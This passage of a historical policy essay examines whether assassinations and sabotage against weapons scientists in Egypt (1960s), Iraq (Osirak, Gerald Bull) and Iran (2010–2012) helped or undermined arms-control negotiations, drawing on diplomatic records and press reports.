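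The programme had technical problems before the attacks began. Its guidance system barely worked in August 1962, before the attack on Krug, and many of the best European firms were reluctant to sell it parts. In November 1963, American and Israeli officials appeared to agree that Egypt's missile capability was limited, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Circular Telegram on U.S.-Israeli Talks On Security Threats* (1963). Missiles and jet aircraft also required foreign currency that Egypt did not have. These problems help explain why the project failed, but they explain the foreign experts' departures less well, because a programme with a poor guidance system needs such experts more. Failure would have led them to leave only if Egypt tired of paying them or they tired of the work.

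The West German pressure that President Kennedy described in April 1963 would not have been enough to make the scientists leave Cairo. At a news conference on 3 April, a reporter told Kennedy that Israel had unofficially asked Washington to use its influence with Bonn. Kennedy answered that the German government had already shown its displeasure and that there was "some question" whether the scientists were breaking the law (Jewish Virtual Library, *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, 1963).

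Job offers in Germany might have drawn the scientists home. Oren lists such offers, along with intimidation and killing, among the means by which Israel expected to remove the experts. The men had gone abroad because postwar Germany had too little work for them, and the offers addressed that. Nobody has published a list matching each departure to an offer or a threat, so it is unknown how many left for each reason. The two probably also worked together, since a man who had received a threatening letter would be more willing to accept a lower salary in Munich. Fear alone could explain why the scientists left, but the job offers would also explain why they left slowly.

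Krug's case supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because he made his promises as a prisoner. He ran the project's purchasing in Europe and gave up his loyalty to it within a few months of questioning. These people were contractors with no stake in Egypt's security. They could leave without betraying their country, and their own government was friendly to Israel, which wanted them gone. None of this applies to an engineer working on his own country's weapon, and no foreign ministry can simply bring him home by finding him a better job. Israel later tried pressuring Iraq's foreign suppliers too.

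If a government pays scientists to leave, the host country can raise their salaries, and others might join the program in the hope of being paid to leave too. But buyouts leave no deaths for the other side to avenge, and a government can admit to them. In this case, violence led to the loss of Israel's intelligence chief and a quarrel over Germany. It also drew effort away from spying on the Arab armies, which the Mossad made a lower priority while Harel's squads were in Europe.

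### What Kennedy offered Nasser

Talks on arms limits had a poor history before anyone attacked a scientist. In 1956 an American envoy, Robert Anderson, had failed to bring Nasser and Ben-Gurion together, but Nasser was still willing to listen to Washington. On 24 August 1962, more than two weeks before Krug disappeared, the American ambassador in Cairo, John Badeau, reported that he had talked with Nasser about a plan for the Palestinian refugees and the American decision to sell Israel Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. Badeau expected Nasser to object publicly once the sale became known, but sensed that he appreciated being told early and in confidence.

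The attacks did not end American contacts over arms control. In February 1963 the White House aide Robert Komer told Kennedy that Nasser and Ben-Gurion were each worried enough about the other's weapons that "both might be receptive" (*Memorandum on Arms Control Initiative in the Near East*, Jewish Virtual Library, 1963). After the bombs had already killed Egyptians, William Polk of the State Department went to Cairo and talked with Nasser for more than two hours. Nasser ruled out meeting Ben-Gurion, but he asked about the surveillance techniques the Americans had developed during the Cuban missile crisis. Polk came away thinking Nasser would discuss controls on highly sophisticated weapons, according to Dickman's minutes (*Task Force Meeting No 1*, 1963).

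A working group narrowed the first approach to cover only nuclear weapons and effective ground-to-ground missiles, because neither side had them yet. In April, Dickman noted that one member, James Grant, had also asked whether outside scientists, including Americans, could be discouraged from doing such work. That would have extended the remedy for the German scientists to all outside scientists.

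Phillips Talbot's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, dated 14 May 1963, sets out the resulting plan. Egypt and Israel would each promise the United States not to develop, test, make or import nuclear weapons or "strategic" missiles. They would declare their peaceful nuclear work and place it under safeguards, preferably the IAEA's. American technicians would get prompt access to any suspicious site, and a refusal would count as evidence of cheating. Israel might receive an American security guarantee that would lapse if the deal did. Egypt could turn its rockets towards a prestigious space programme, an inducement much like the one for its engineers. Americans would perhaps take part in the programme, which would also give them a means of inspection.

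Talbot thought Nasser might be easier to convince than Ben-Gurion because Israel was well ahead in nuclear technology and would soon overtake Egypt in missiles. In Fearon's terms, Israel was the rising state, even though it was the one attacking scientists to slow its rival. A freeze would have protected Egypt from a shift in power that it could not match. American officials took that shift seriously. Kennedy had worried about Dimona since before his inauguration, and he separately pressed Israel to accept inspections there, as the National Security Archive describes.

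Kennedy's envoy, John McCloy, a former American high commissioner in occupied Germany, met Nasser in Cairo at the end of June 1963. He was supposed to go on to Israel, where Ben-Gurion had just resigned, but the published record of his mission, as listed in the State Department's *Topical List of Documents*, covers only meetings with Nasser. He returned without an agreement.

Washington then asked for less, and the letter that Kennedy proposed to exchange with Nasser contained no limit on missiles. It praised Egypt for signing the partial nuclear test ban at once and asked Nasser only to confirm that he would not seek nuclear weapons, according to the text printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Komer doubted that Nasser would agree and expected the letter to be the "final tailing off" of the effort, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963,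 Volume XVIII, Near East, 1962-1963*.

### Did the attacks sink the mission?

Nobody says so in Dickman's minutes, Talbot's plan, Kennedy's draft letter or Komer's note. The only link made in these documents is Talbot's, and it suggests the opposite. He listed the "public furor" over the German experts among six reasons why the moment was right for an American approach. The Swiss arrests and Harel's leaks had fed that furor, so the campaign may have accidentally helped to put arms control on the agenda. The evidence for this is thin, since the furor was only one of Talbot's six reasons.

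The fullest account of Nasser's reasons dates from 1964, when Talbot went to Cairo to try again. According to Talbot's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Arab Republic*, Nasser said that Egypt had started its missile programme in 1960 as a deterrent, when the Soviet Union was withholding spare parts and he could not buy arms elsewhere. He would not discuss numbers. He said limiting arms was pointless because the Arabs could not trust Israel, which had invaded Sinai in 1956, a year after the Americans had talked about balancing Israeli and Arab forces. He did not mention the scientists. Talbot's reference to the McCloy talks, in which Nasser had treated inspection of his reactors as an infringement of sovereignty, does not mention the attacks either. If Nasser did complain about the attacks, the complaint is most likely to be in McCloy's own cables of 28 and 30 June 1963.

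Nasser did not mention the attacks when he listed his grievances against Israel to an American official, though the murder of Egyptian workers would have been a strong one to add. But raising it would have drawn attention to how much his deterrent depended on hired Germans. He may also have been unsure what had happened to Krug, since the Mossad had spread stories that Krug had run off with the money or fallen out with his Egyptian employers. Nasser's silence makes it unlikely that the attacks were his main reason, but they may still have hardened his position.

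The four tests give the same result. Before the attacks there were no talks on arms limits, and Nasser later said his distrust of Israel went back to 1956. Harel was not a spoiler in Stedman's sense, because he had no peace process to wreck. Contact between Washington and Cairo grew in the months after the first attacks. Over the next two years, Egypt's position softened slightly on nuclear weapons but did not change on missiles. In 1964 Nasser told Talbot that he might put a nuclear pledge in a letter and might accept IAEA safeguards on a future reactor. Self-interest would explain this difference, since Egypt could not build a nuclear weapon anyway and gave up nothing by promising not to try. Anger at the murder of engineers would not obviously explain it.

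There are plenty of other causes. Nasser told Talbot that Israel's purchase of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles meant aircraft alone were no longer much of a deterrent, which gave him a reason to want missiles as well. He was also quarrelling with Washington over his army's intervention in Yemen, and any public hint of a bargain with Israel would have damaged his standing with the Arab public. Talbot suspected that Egypt's missiles still had serious technical problems that Nasser did not want to reveal, or else that Nasser was keeping the missiles as a bargaining counter.

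If Talbot was right, weakening the programme could have made a deal harder, apart from any anger it caused. A government that does not know whether its rockets will work has little idea what a limit on them is worth, and it has good reason to hide how bad they are. An airgram in the Jewish Virtual Library shows that in June 1966, after most of the Germans had left, Washington was still trying to establish what Egypt would promise on missiles.

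## Iraq's reactor programme and supergun, 1979–1990

Like Egypt, Iraq bought its programme abroad, but it dealt with governments instead of hiring individual engineers. Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak, and a smaller companion. This history comes from *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005).

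Osirak still gave Iraq two possible routes to a bomb. Iraq could divert the reactor's fuel, uranium enriched to 93%, straight into a weapon. It could also put natural uranium in or around the core, where neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

The talks that an attack could help or harm were therefore those between Iraq and its suppliers about fuel and inspection, in which Israel took no part.

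### Fuel, oil and bombs

In the late 1970s France developed a fuel called caramel, enriched to only about 7%, which would run the reactor but was useless in a bomb. France tried to persuade Iraq to take it instead of the 93% fuel. Iraq refused, and according to Time's *France: The Iraqi Bombshell* (1980) it reportedly threatened to cut off oil sales to France worth more than $3 billion a year. France gave way, and Reiter thinks it did so largely because caramel was not yet commercially available. France shipped about 12 kilograms of the weapons-grade fuel in 1980.

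The attacks took place around this bargaining. In April 1979 saboteurs damaged the reactor cores near Toulon, days before they were due to leave for Iraq. The French suspected the Mossad. Time reported in 1980 that the damage had delayed the programme by months. A later Time article, *Attack – and Fallout*, put the delay in delivery at two years.

On 14 June 1980 someone killed Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist working for Iraq, in his Paris hotel room. According to Bass and Jenkins's *A Review of Recent Trends in International Terrorism and Nuclear Incidents Abroad* (1983), he was Iraq's key technical liaison with France over the Osirak reactor and had just spent a week at the French atomic energy commission. Most observers assumed that he was killed because of his work, though *Time* found the French police less convinced. The National Security Archive, a research group in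 Washington, attributes the killing to Israel in an introduction that Shafaq News republished as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). Reiter writes only that Israeli agents may have been behind this murder and those of two Iraqi engineers.

That August a bomb wrecked the Rome premises of SNIA-Techint, an Italian company that had supplied Iraq with nuclear technology. Another bomb hit the home of a bookseller in France who shared a name with an Osirak researcher. A previously unknown Islamic group claimed both attacks, and Bass and Jenkins presume that it was pro-Iranian. But Jordan and Whitlark's article for Georgia Tech lists the Rome bombing as an alleged Mossad operation. Iran had a motive, since it bombed the reactor site seven weeks later, soon after its war with Iraq began.

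None of this visibly changed what the suppliers did. Just before the August bombs, the French prime minister had assured Iraq's ambassador that France would deliver both the reactors and the highly enriched fuel. France and Italy went on working with Iraq until the air strike of June 1981. Shortly before that strike, and less than a year after the August bombs, SNIA-Techint was settling the details of a study for a power reactor more than ten times as powerful as Osirak, according to a CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983).

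Intimidation did work on Cora Engineering, a Swiss company that sold Pakistan parts probably meant for an enrichment plant. After a bomb went off at the home of one of its executives in early 1981 and a caller threatened more attacks, Cora stopped its deliveries. Bass and Jenkins treat this as evidence that such violence sometimes succeeds. It may have failed against Iraq's suppliers because their governments wanted the trade to continue. France needed Iraqi oil, and Italy was a major seller of arms to Baghdad.

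On 25 July 1980 a French official told American diplomats that France was irradiating the fuel for Iraq's reactor before shipping it, which would make it unusable in a weapon. France would also allow only one load of fuel at a time and keep its own people at the site. The official said France could not publicise some of these steps because the Iraqis did not know about them. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) describes the cable that recorded this meeting.

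El-Meshad had died six weeks earlier, but there is little reason to think his death prompted the precautions. The official described some of them as already in place, and American diplomats had been worrying about the sale since 1979. The secrecy probably mattered more, because France could not easily reassure Israel with precautions it was hiding from Iraq. It is unclear whether the French ever told Israel about them. Fearon thought this kind of private information could prevent a bargain, though here it was held by France, a third party, rather than by one of the adversaries.

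### The air strike and the terms for a new reactor

When Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, the French evacuated 350 of their 400 engineers and technicians. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the buildings were unsafe. The inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. El-Meshad's murder had not led to any known loss of access for inspectors.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor before it started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's government announced the raid the next day and argued that the reactor was close to operating and would make bombs for use against Israel, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 84179* (2023).

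Israel attacked in the belief that diplomacy had failed, as one would expect from the selection effect. A year earlier the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, Samuel Lewis, had warned that Israel would feel compelled to act unless French policy changed. But French policy may have been about to change. François Mitterrand had become president in May 1981, weeks before the raid, and Reiter describes him as friendlier to Israel than earlier French leaders and more committed to controlling nuclear exports.

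French terms became tougher. In January 1982 the foreign minister, Claude Cheysson, told parliament that France would supply a rebuilt reactor only with caramel fuel. French officials added that the IAEA would have to keep the new installations under permanent control, and that France wanted its own experts posted there. JTA's *France Places Conditions on Reconstructing Iraq's Nuke Reactor* cites unofficial reports that Iraq had accepted these conditions. The CIA assessment of June 1983 mentions a recent Iraqi request to put the Italian-built facilities under safeguards, and predicts that both France and Italy will insist on stricter safeguards.

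Reiter doubts that the strike achieved what two years of sabotage and murder had not, although it appeared to. He found no solid evidence that the raid caused the change over caramel fuel. Mitterrand's election and the fuel's commercial readiness might have produced that change anyway. Iraq had also lost much of the leverage it used in 1980. The CIA noted that the war with Iran had sharply cut Iraq's oil exports and that a world surplus had made other sellers easier to deal with.

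The raid probably contributed in two other ways. Saddam responded by appealing for international help in getting nuclear weapons for the Arabs, and the CIA thought his appeal made Western suppliers more aware of what they were selling. The raid also destroyed the reactor that the 1975 contract covered. Before June 1981 France could withhold the 93% fuel only by breaking that contract, but afterwards it could write caramel fuel into a new agreement. This second effect is an inference, but it would explain why France could then ask openly for what it had failed to get before.

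The new terms were never applied to a reactor, because France eventually declined to rebuild. In December 1981 the talks were going slowly because the Iraqis seemed unsure which site and fuel they wanted, according to a British telegram from Baghdad summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023). Two IAEA inspectors had just received unrestricted access to the bombed site and found the radioactive material intact.

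Caramel would have closed the first route to a bomb but not the second. Five scientists warned in JTA's *Scientists Warn Against Selling Even Low Grade Nuclear Fuel to Iraq* that Iraq could still make plutonium from a layer of natural uranium.

### A secret programme

Iraq could cooperate with inspectors because Saddam had shifted his hopes to a secret programme. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom his government had imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. By Reiter's account, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the work must be secret. Jafar talked him out of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." The unrestricted access that inspectors received that December therefore looks much less like progress, since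 Iraq was keeping to the formal terms of its safeguards because doing so helped to hide the real programme.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources to conclude that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability despite gross inefficiency. Before the raid, she writes, the effort was "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*), and Saddam had not secured the basic organisation or budget for it. The raid gave officials who wanted a weapon a chance to persuade him.

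According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in both, much less than Reiter's figures imply. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, since Iraq spent most of the decade at war with Iran, and the Iranian revolution had already increased its interest in a bomb. But even a tenfold increase indicates that the government had begun to pursue the programme with a clear purpose.

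Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether Iraq was already trying to build a weapon before the raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979. If so, the raid enlarged an existing effort. Reiter's source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a professional liar, and a former weapons inspector who had written with Hamza concluded that he had begun to exaggerate. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems safer to rely on, and it fits better with Jafar's imprisonment at the time.

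Outsiders lost sight of the programme as it grew. In June 1983, almost two years after Jafar's release, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. It believed any weapon would depend on buying a large foreign reactor, but Iraq was turning to enrichment. Tobey warned that killing scientists makes a programme more secretive, and bombing a reactor seems to have had the same effect. Outsiders could not have negotiated limits on enrichment plants they did not know about.

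### Was the delay worth having?

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991, and that inspections imposed after the war put an end to its programme. Ford (2004), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, finds such strikes valuable because they buy time. According to USC Dornsife, Bill Clinton called the raid "a really good thing" in retrospect. Jeremy Tamsett makes the most careful version of the argument, which Reiter describes and disputes. Tamsett holds that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time.

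A sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The Iraqis expected Osirak to make roughly 2 kilograms a year, while the French estimated 4 and the Israelis 8. The CIA thought 1 kilogram was likely, or as much as 10 if Iraq surrounded the core with uranium, though it strongly believed the French or the IAEA would detect this. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians would have been watching, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

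Reiter has the stronger argument about Osirak itself, but it is weakened by the fact that Iraq had committed to admit the French technicians only until 1989 and had already shut out the IAEA once. Tamsett is right that enrichment was slow. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. If the raid did delay Iraq, the delay proved valuable because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the resulting war exposed his programme. Nobody in 1981 could have counted on that. Without the war, Israel would have faced a larger programme than the one it bombed, hidden from inspectors.

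### What the killings contributed

Saddam's treatment of Jafar helps to separate the effect of the killings from that of the air strike. He kept Jafar in prison for fifteen months after el-Meshad was murdered. If the murder had frightened Saddam into a race for the bomb, or left a gap he urgently needed to fill, he would have had an obvious reason to release his best physicist sooner. He released Jafar three months after the strike, and spoke then of Israeli aggression.

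There is also no sign that el-Meshad's death slowed Osirak, which was nearing completion a year later. In the bargaining model's terms, he seems to have been replaceable. The damage near Toulon did cause a delay, because the French had to repair or replace the cores. The killings may have added to Saddam's sense that Israel would stop at nothing, and so made him more willing to listen in 1981. But the changes in Iraq's programme, in French terms and in what inspectors could learn all came after the bombing of the reactor.

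### Gerald Bull and the supergun

El-Meshad was one of many specialists, so the case of Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, is a better test of whether killing an irreplaceable expert can stop a weapon. Bull was designing a gun for Iraq with a barrel about 150 metres long, and few people knew as much about long-range artillery. In March 1990 someone shot him dead outside his apartment in Brussels. Tobey notes that the police ruled out robbery because Bull still had $20,000 in his pocket. No government was negotiating with Iraq over the gun, so the case can show only whether the killing delayed the weapon, not how it affected a settlement.

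Iraq never completed the gun, but Bull's killing may not have been decisive. About three weeks after his death, British customs officers seized steel tubes for the barrel at the port of Teesport, and other European countries stopped further parts. The Gulf War followed within a year, and Iraq had to surrender what remained of the project to United Nations inspectors.

The seizures might have stopped the gun even if Bull had lived, because Iraq had ordered the barrel from British steelmakers and would have struggled to make it at home. It is harder to say what would have happened if Bull had died but the tubes had arrived. Other engineers would have had his drawings and most of a barrel, though perhaps not the judgement to make the gun work. Wellerstein's point about the Manhattan Project applies here too. Killing Bull two years earlier, before factories had his specifications, would probably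 have done more damage to the project and left no parts for customs officers to seize.

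## Killings in Iran before the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran provides the best evidence that killings need not prevent an agreement. Attackers killed four men linked to its nuclear programme between January 2010 and January 2012. In July 2015 Iran accepted the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited the programme in return for relief from sanctions. Unlike Egypt or Iraq, Iran was negotiating directly with governments that wanted to limit its work: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Israel, the main suspect in the killings, did not take part in the talks.

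### The attacks and the talks on one timeline

Many lists of the dead begin with Ardeshire Hassanpour, whose gas poisoning in January 2007 may have been an accident. The American firm Stratfor reported that the Mossad had killed him, according to *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011). In 2014 his sister accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of killing him. Iranian officials left him out when they listed their murdered scientists for the United Nations in 2010 and the IAEA in 2011, so his death probably had no effect on the talks.

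Nobody doubts that the other four were murdered. Masoud Ali-Mohammadi was a physics professor and Majid Shahriari a nuclear engineer. The head of Iran's nuclear programme later confirmed that Darioush Rezaeinejad, who was 35, had ties to it. Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan was a commercial manager at the Natanz enrichment plant. Israel has never admitted to the killings. A former American intelligence official told Kreider and Momtaz that whenever his side asked, the Israelis smiled and said, "We have no idea what you are talking about." By January 2012 the New York Times was reporting that experts believed Israel was mainly responsible, according to Physics Today's *Three national newspapers spotlight killings of Iranian nuclear scientists*.

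The diplomatic dates below come mostly from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*.

| Date | Attacks | Talks and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | | Iran agrees in principle to swap most of its enriched uranium for reactor fuel, then tries to change the terms |
| 12 January 2010 | Bomb kills Ali-Mohammadi | |
| February–July 2010 | | Iran starts enriching to 20%; the UN, United States and EU tighten sanctions |
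| 29 November 2010 | Bombs kill Shahriari and wound Fereydoon Abbasi | |
| December 2010–January 2011 | | Talks in Geneva and Istanbul produce no agreement |
| 23 July 2011 | Gunmen kill Rezaeinejad | |
| November 2011–January 2012 | | IAEA reports on suspected weapons work; new American banking sanctions and an EU oil embargo follow |
| 11 January 2012 | Bomb kills Ahmadi Roshan | |
| April–June 2012 | | Talks resume in Istanbul, Baghdad and Moscow |
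| March 2013 | | Senior American and Iranian officials meet secretly in Oman |
| June 2013 | | Iranians elect Hassan Rouhani president |
| 24 November 2013 | | Interim accord |
| 14 July 2015 | | JCPOA |

Opposition inside Iran was already threatening the fuel swap before Ali-Mohammadi died. Four months after his death, Iran offered in a declaration with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium to Turkey. This time France, Russia and the United States refused, objecting that Iran's stockpile had grown and that the offer did not address its enrichment to 20%. The first killing may have affected opinion in Tehran, but it did not stop the government from making an offer.

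### Geneva, a week after the bombs

The bombs of November 2010 went off a week before Iran was due to meet the six powers for the first time in 14 months. An attacker who wanted to spoil the talks might have chosen that date, but the Jerusalem Post judged that the chances of progress had been low even before the attack. Iranian officials had said that they would not discuss limits on enrichment, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had said the talks would be fruitful only if the powers lifted four rounds of UN sanctions, according to Global Issues' *Time Runs Short for Progress on Iran Nuke Talks* (2010).

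Iran's negotiator, Saeed Jalili, opened the meeting by raising the killing of a nuclear scientist. Iranian media reported that he condemned the powers for their silence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran resumes nuclear talks, but decries nuclear scientist's assassination*. European sources described him as more diplomatic, saying that he told the meeting the attacks had burdened the atmosphere and that Catherine Ashton, the EU's foreign policy chief, responded by "thoroughly condemning" them. Iran Times, which gives both versions, adds that the United States had condemned the attacks a week earlier.

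The Iranians were then more open to discussing their nuclear programme than the other side had expected, and agreed to meet again in Turkey in January (DW's *Nuclear negotiations*, 2010). The contrast with Jalili's public protest suggests that they were under domestic pressure. According to Global Issues, too, the Iranians seemed to feel they had to look tough after the killing.

On 10 December 2010, Iran's ambassador told the United Nations that neither political and economic pressure nor terrorist attacks could stop Iran from exercising its right to peaceful nuclear energy (United Nations, *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative*, 2010). By grouping sanctions with murder, he made a later concession harder to defend at home, because critics could call it a surrender to both.

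The Istanbul meeting in January 2011 failed over a dispute that began years before the bombings of Iranian scientists. Iran wanted the powers to recognise a right to enrich uranium and to lift sanctions before it would discuss a fuel swap or more openness, and the powers refused.

### Abbasi and the inspectors

A 2007 Security Council resolution listed Abbasi first among Iranians involved in nuclear or missile work, and Iranian officials said this had made him a target. A few months after the bomb wounded him, Iran made him head of its Atomic Energy Organization, according to Arab News. He held the post until 2013, and an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025.

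Abbasi's speech to the IAEA's general conference in September 2011 is the clearest sign of damage to Iran's relations with inspectors. Tobey found it venomous but had to rely on a poor translation. According to the IAEA's official record, Abbasi said that the agency's own conduct had "prepared the ground" for the killings and had to change. He complained that experts' names and addresses appeared in sanctions lists, although the Security Council and the EU had drawn up those lists, not the IAEA. He also asked member states to condemn the killings and to help close the case against Iran's nuclear programme, which Iran wanted anyway. But he said that Iran was ready to cooperate as before, and he thanked the inspectors who "followed their consciences".

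That November the IAEA published a long report on Iran's suspected weapons work. Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, that releasing scientists' names had made them targets for assassination. Kreider and Momtaz found that the report named only one scientist. Soltanieh's complaint was also about publishing names, whereas inspectors mostly need to receive them in confidence. A government that distrusts the agency may see little difference, since it has to assume that anything it tells inspectors could leak.

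Iran continued to admit inspectors despite the killings. After Ahmadi Roshan's death in January 2012, the Iranian news agency ISNA (2012) reported that Soltanieh had again written to ask the IAEA to condemn the killings. By the end of the month, an IAEA team was in Tehran to discuss the suspected weapons work. In September 2012, Abbasi accused the IAEA of indifference to the killings and made insinuations about its inspectors (Sahimi, *Atom Chief Slams IAEA, Reports Sabotage; Khamenei*, 2012). He met Amano the same week, and Amano said his negotiators were ready for more talks (IAEA, 2012). Inspectors continued to count the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's underground Fordow plant throughout 2012.

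The IAEA's inquiry into past weapons work, the part of its job that depended most on talking to scientists, did stall. In June 2013 its director general, Yukiya Amano, reported no progress. The killings gave Iran one reason to keep its experts away from foreigners. Another was the organised weapons programme that the IAEA concluded in 2015 Iran had run before 2003. A government hiding such a programme would have resisted interviews even if nobody had threatened its scientists.

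### Retaliation

Soltanieh said in September 2011 that Iran "is not going to retaliate". Tobey took this partly as a reminder that it could. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, a bomb in New Delhi wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat. Time magazine later reported that Iran had attempted up to 20 hurried attacks on Israeli missions that year. Iran denied involvement.

These attacks did not stop the nuclear talks. Iran met the six powers in Istanbul on 14 April 2012, and both sides called the meeting positive. Israel was not a party to the talks, so it could not withdraw from them. The alleged plot against the Saudi ambassador in Washington posed a greater risk to the talks because the United States was taking part. American officials made the allegation public on 11 October 2011, and ten days later Ashton wrote to Jalili on behalf of the six powers, calling for "meaningful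 discussions". If the plot had succeeded, the United States would probably have found it much harder to continue negotiating.

### The Oman channel and the end of the killings

American and Iranian officials began exploring secret talks while the killings continued. American sources told Al-Monitor (*Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel*, 2015) that contacts through Oman began in 2011 and 2012 with preparatory meetings between lower-level officials. Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, said the first meeting took place in Muscat, the Omani capital, in 2012.

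Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, approved the talks on conditions. According to Salehi, negotiators were to discuss only the nuclear issue, seek quick and concrete results, and press Iran's demands, including its right to enrich uranium. RFE/RL reports no condition about the killings. If fear of further attacks had been the main obstacle to talks, Khamenei would have had good reason to ask for a halt to them. Limiting the talks to nuclear matters may even have helped keep the killings off the agenda.

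In March 2013 President Obama sent William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, to Muscat with Jake Sullivan and five other officials (MPR News, *How the Iran deal happened*, 2013). Rouhani heard about the talks from Salehi only after winning the election that June, according to Al-Monitor (2015).

By then more than a year had passed since the last confirmed killing of a nuclear scientist. CBS News' *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists*, published in March 2014, gives the best-known explanation. Dan Raviv, who had co-written a book on Israeli intelligence, reported that sources close to the Israeli agencies had felt "more than a hint" of pressure from the Obama administration to stop the killings. The Mossad had also decided that the campaign was too dangerous for its best agents. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had since told the agency to look for evidence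 that Iran was cheating on the interim accord.

Raviv did not date the American pressure on Israel. Some later accounts say the campaign ended in 2013, but that fits poorly with a last killing in January 2012. If the United States pressed Israel early in 2012, the pressure may have helped make the April talks possible. If it did so only in 2013, it was asking Israel to continue a pause that had already lasted a year.

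The Mossad's own fears could explain the pause even if the United States applied no pressure. In May 2012 Iran hanged a man for Ali-Mohammadi's murder and announced 14 more arrests. Some of the confessions were worthless, and one prisoner later told the BBC that his interrogators had tortured him into calling himself a spy. But Western intelligence officials told Time that Iran had broken up two Mossad-backed spy rings.

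The pause in killings may also have been incomplete. On the weekend of 28–29 September 2013, Mojtaba Ahmadi, who commanded Iran's cyber warfare headquarters, was found shot dead. *Science in the Crosshairs* (Howard, 2013) reports that many people suspected Israel, although officials had said nothing. Ahmadi was not a nuclear scientist, and the killer's motive is unknown. The timing would have suited someone trying to derail negotiations, because Obama had telephoned Rouhani on 27 September, the highest-level contact between the United States and Iran since 1979. Talks went ahead in Geneva in mid-October, and the interim accord followed within eight weeks.

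The timing of the killings weakens the argument that Iran proves diplomacy can survive assassinations. The interim accord came 22 months after the last confirmed killing of a scientist, and the JCPOA came three and a half years after it. Diplomacy did resume after the killings, but nobody knows whether the serious talks of 2013 to 2015 would have survived another one.

### Did the killings help?

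Supporters of covert action could argue that it gained time. Sir John Sawers, the head of British intelligence, said in October 2010 that the longer international efforts delayed an Iranian weapon, "the more time we create for a political solution to be found". He was defending intelligence operations in general, not killings. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, later called the assassinations the most effective method anyone had used against Iran's programme. He said they had removed experienced people, frightened others into leaving and forced Iran into elaborate security measures, which together delayed the programme by years.

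The effect of the killings is hard to see in Iran's enrichment figures. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% a month after the first killing. In June 2011 it announced that it would triple production of 20% enriched uranium, and by November 2012 it had installed all of the roughly 2,800 centrifuges that Fordow could hold. The programme's growth caused widespread alarm, though it might have been even faster without the killings.

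The killings may have done more harm to weapons design, since Shahriari was an expert on how neutrons move, which matters for bombs as well as reactors. But it is unclear how much design work Iran was doing when the killings began. American intelligence officials told the Senate in February 2011 that Iran had not decided whether it wanted a weapon. The first confirmed killing came in January 2010, and in 2015 the IAEA reported no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. The deaths may have discouraged Iran from restarting that work, but no public evidence shows this.

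Schram's argument for hassling also requires the attacker to become more willing to accept a deal, but Israel did not become more willing. In 2011 and 2012 it repeatedly indicated that it might soon bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and in March 2015 Netanyahu told the US Congress that the emerging deal would all but guarantee Iran nuclear weapons.

Israel's threats of war may have contributed more to the deal than the killings did. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) argues that the United States feared Israel would drag it into a conflict, so it increased its own pressure on Iran and worked to hold Israel back. If so, Israel helped bring about the sanctions that preceded the deal, but it could have made the same threats without killing anyone.

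### What changed between 2011 and 2013

The sanctions that followed the IAEA's report hit Iran's banks and its oil sales to Europe. Rouhani campaigned on easing them and on engaging with the West, and his victory gave the secret channel "a new spark", according to The National's *US and Iran held secret talks on nuclear deal for a year*. The two countries held two secret meetings soon after he took office in August and two more in October.

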